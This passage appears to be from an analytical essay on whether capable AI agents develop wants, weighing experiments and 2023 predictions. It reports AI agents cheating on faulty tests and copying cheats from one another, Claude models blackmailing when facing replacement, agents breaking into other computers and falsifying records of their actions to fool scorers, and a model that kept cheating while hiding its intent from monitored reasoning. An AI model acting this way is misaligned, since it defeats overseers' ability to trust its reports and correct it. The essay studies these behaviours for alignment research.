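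In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, even though the record did not show that anyone's work had been accepted. In networks without warnings, 30% of the other agents were cheating three rounds after a planted agent began to cheat. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The results might still reflect a stable interest in approval that the record directed towards cheating. One of Vaid's comparisons supports this. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. This sensitivity to cues doesn't rule out a stable interest, since a rat's desire for food also depends on cues and rats still have hunger.

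Other results fit that explanation less well. Many agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected in the record, including 34% of those in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat. An agent seeking approval should have avoided it. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so agents may have copied the cheat partly because it was the only working example they had seen. Vaid's experiments are stronger evidence of how a behaviour spreads than of what the agents wanted. They don't show whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or the training data for later models.

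The models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating rate of GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, rose from 9% to 86% after a single example. If ability alone produced this kind of interest in passing tests, the stronger model should have shown more of it. However, Vaid cites a study of another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

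### Preferences and internal states

A model might have stable preferences that never show up as cheating. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for them by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an animal. They fitted the answers to a standard model of choice:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is the average value the model appears to place on an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a circular pattern found in some patients with frontal-lobe damage.

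So consistency seems to increase with ability, which is roughly what we would expect if wanting comes with ability. But these rankings are only answers to questions. A person can rank films they will never bother to watch, and Mazeika's models mostly did not have to give anything up to get what they chose. Critics also doubt that the answers are stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that language models' apparent cultural values often changed with the format of the question. Making a model choose between two options can also produce a preference where it would otherwise have expressed none.

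Some behaviour looks more like an attempt to act on a preference. In July 2026, Anthropic used the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Using the term this way assumes that the model has a motivation. To establish that it does, researchers would have to show that the same model protects other models across unrelated tasks, even when doing so interferes with the work it was asked to do.

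Even then, hard tasks might not be the cause. In earlier tests, Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now traces this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If both claims are right, the apparent wish to survive came from that text, and developers could remove it while making models more capable. That would count against the view that such a wish comes with ability.

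A few researchers have looked for states inside models that function like motives. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes a pattern of activity in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic's researchers labelled "desperation". The label doesn't imply that the model felt desperate. The activity rose when the model was under pressure, and made blackmail and cheating more likely. Extreme hunger similarly changed how Birch's chimpanzees approached a problem they already had. Such a state could make a model pursue an assigned goal more recklessly without giving it any goal of its own.

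Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on how two models represent grading. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, internal patterns differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the pattern that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

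That last experiment is more informative than detecting a pattern, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. It still doesn't establish incentive salience, since a student who forgets what an examiner looks for will also do worse, whether or not the student cares about marks. Vaid's probe of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, raises a similar difficulty. An accepted cheat moved the model's internal state about halfway towards its state when told that cheating was allowed, so the shift may reflect permission rather than temptation. The effect was smaller for an unlabelled cheat, but the two estimates overlapped.

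### Scoring the predictions of 2023

Soares predicted that AI would behave more as if it wanted things as it got better at long tasks, and it has. The agents of 2026 can work for days and get past obstacles that nobody warned them about. Soares deserves only modest credit for the prediction, since Christiano and Kokotajlo expected the same thing, and he himself thought the two were linked almost by definition.

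His more worrying claim was that a system good at removing obstacles would come to treat people who tried to stop it as obstacles. The incidents of 2026 offer little support for this so far, although agents that will break into another company's computers to pass a test are still dangerous. Anthropic's models sometimes tried to end the task themselves. The agents in the July incident did try to falsify records of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, their stated reason was always to fool the automatic scorer, never to deceive people.

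Soares also expected that systems trained to achieve one thing would end up wanting another. The o3 results support him, because the late version sided with graders against the company whose intentions the graders were supposed to represent. The results support Christiano more specifically, because he had expected highly rewarded systems to want reward, or something that went with it, whatever the length of their tasks. The growing preference for graders was very clear both on short programming problems that the model answered in one go and in the promise task, where it worked as an agent. On another set of agentic programming exercises, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed, so the increase had no clear link to the length of the test.

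This doesn't settle the question in Christiano's favor, because Højmark and colleagues varied the length of the tests, not of the training. A fairer comparison would train one copy of a model on many short tasks and another on fewer long ones until they were equally capable, then try to change their goals. Soares's argument implies that the copy trained on long tasks would keep more of its old goals, while Christiano's implies no particular difference.

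Christiano also objected that an owner could change what an AI wanted by giving it different instructions. That is true of the model in the grid, apart from its tendency to go for keys. It is less true of the late version of o3. In one example, that model was asked for a random odd number but gave an even one after reading a stray note suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. Greenblatt had warned that his reassurance would weaken if agents got most of their ability from reinforcement learning, and o3 is the kind of model he had in mind.

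Kokotajlo and Soares both put some hope in models' written reasoning. It was useful to METR in July, when agents wrote openly about cheating and did little to disguise their reasoning, even while they tampered with the record of their actions. But written reasoning is incomplete if models can take account of a grader without mentioning it, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently did. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.
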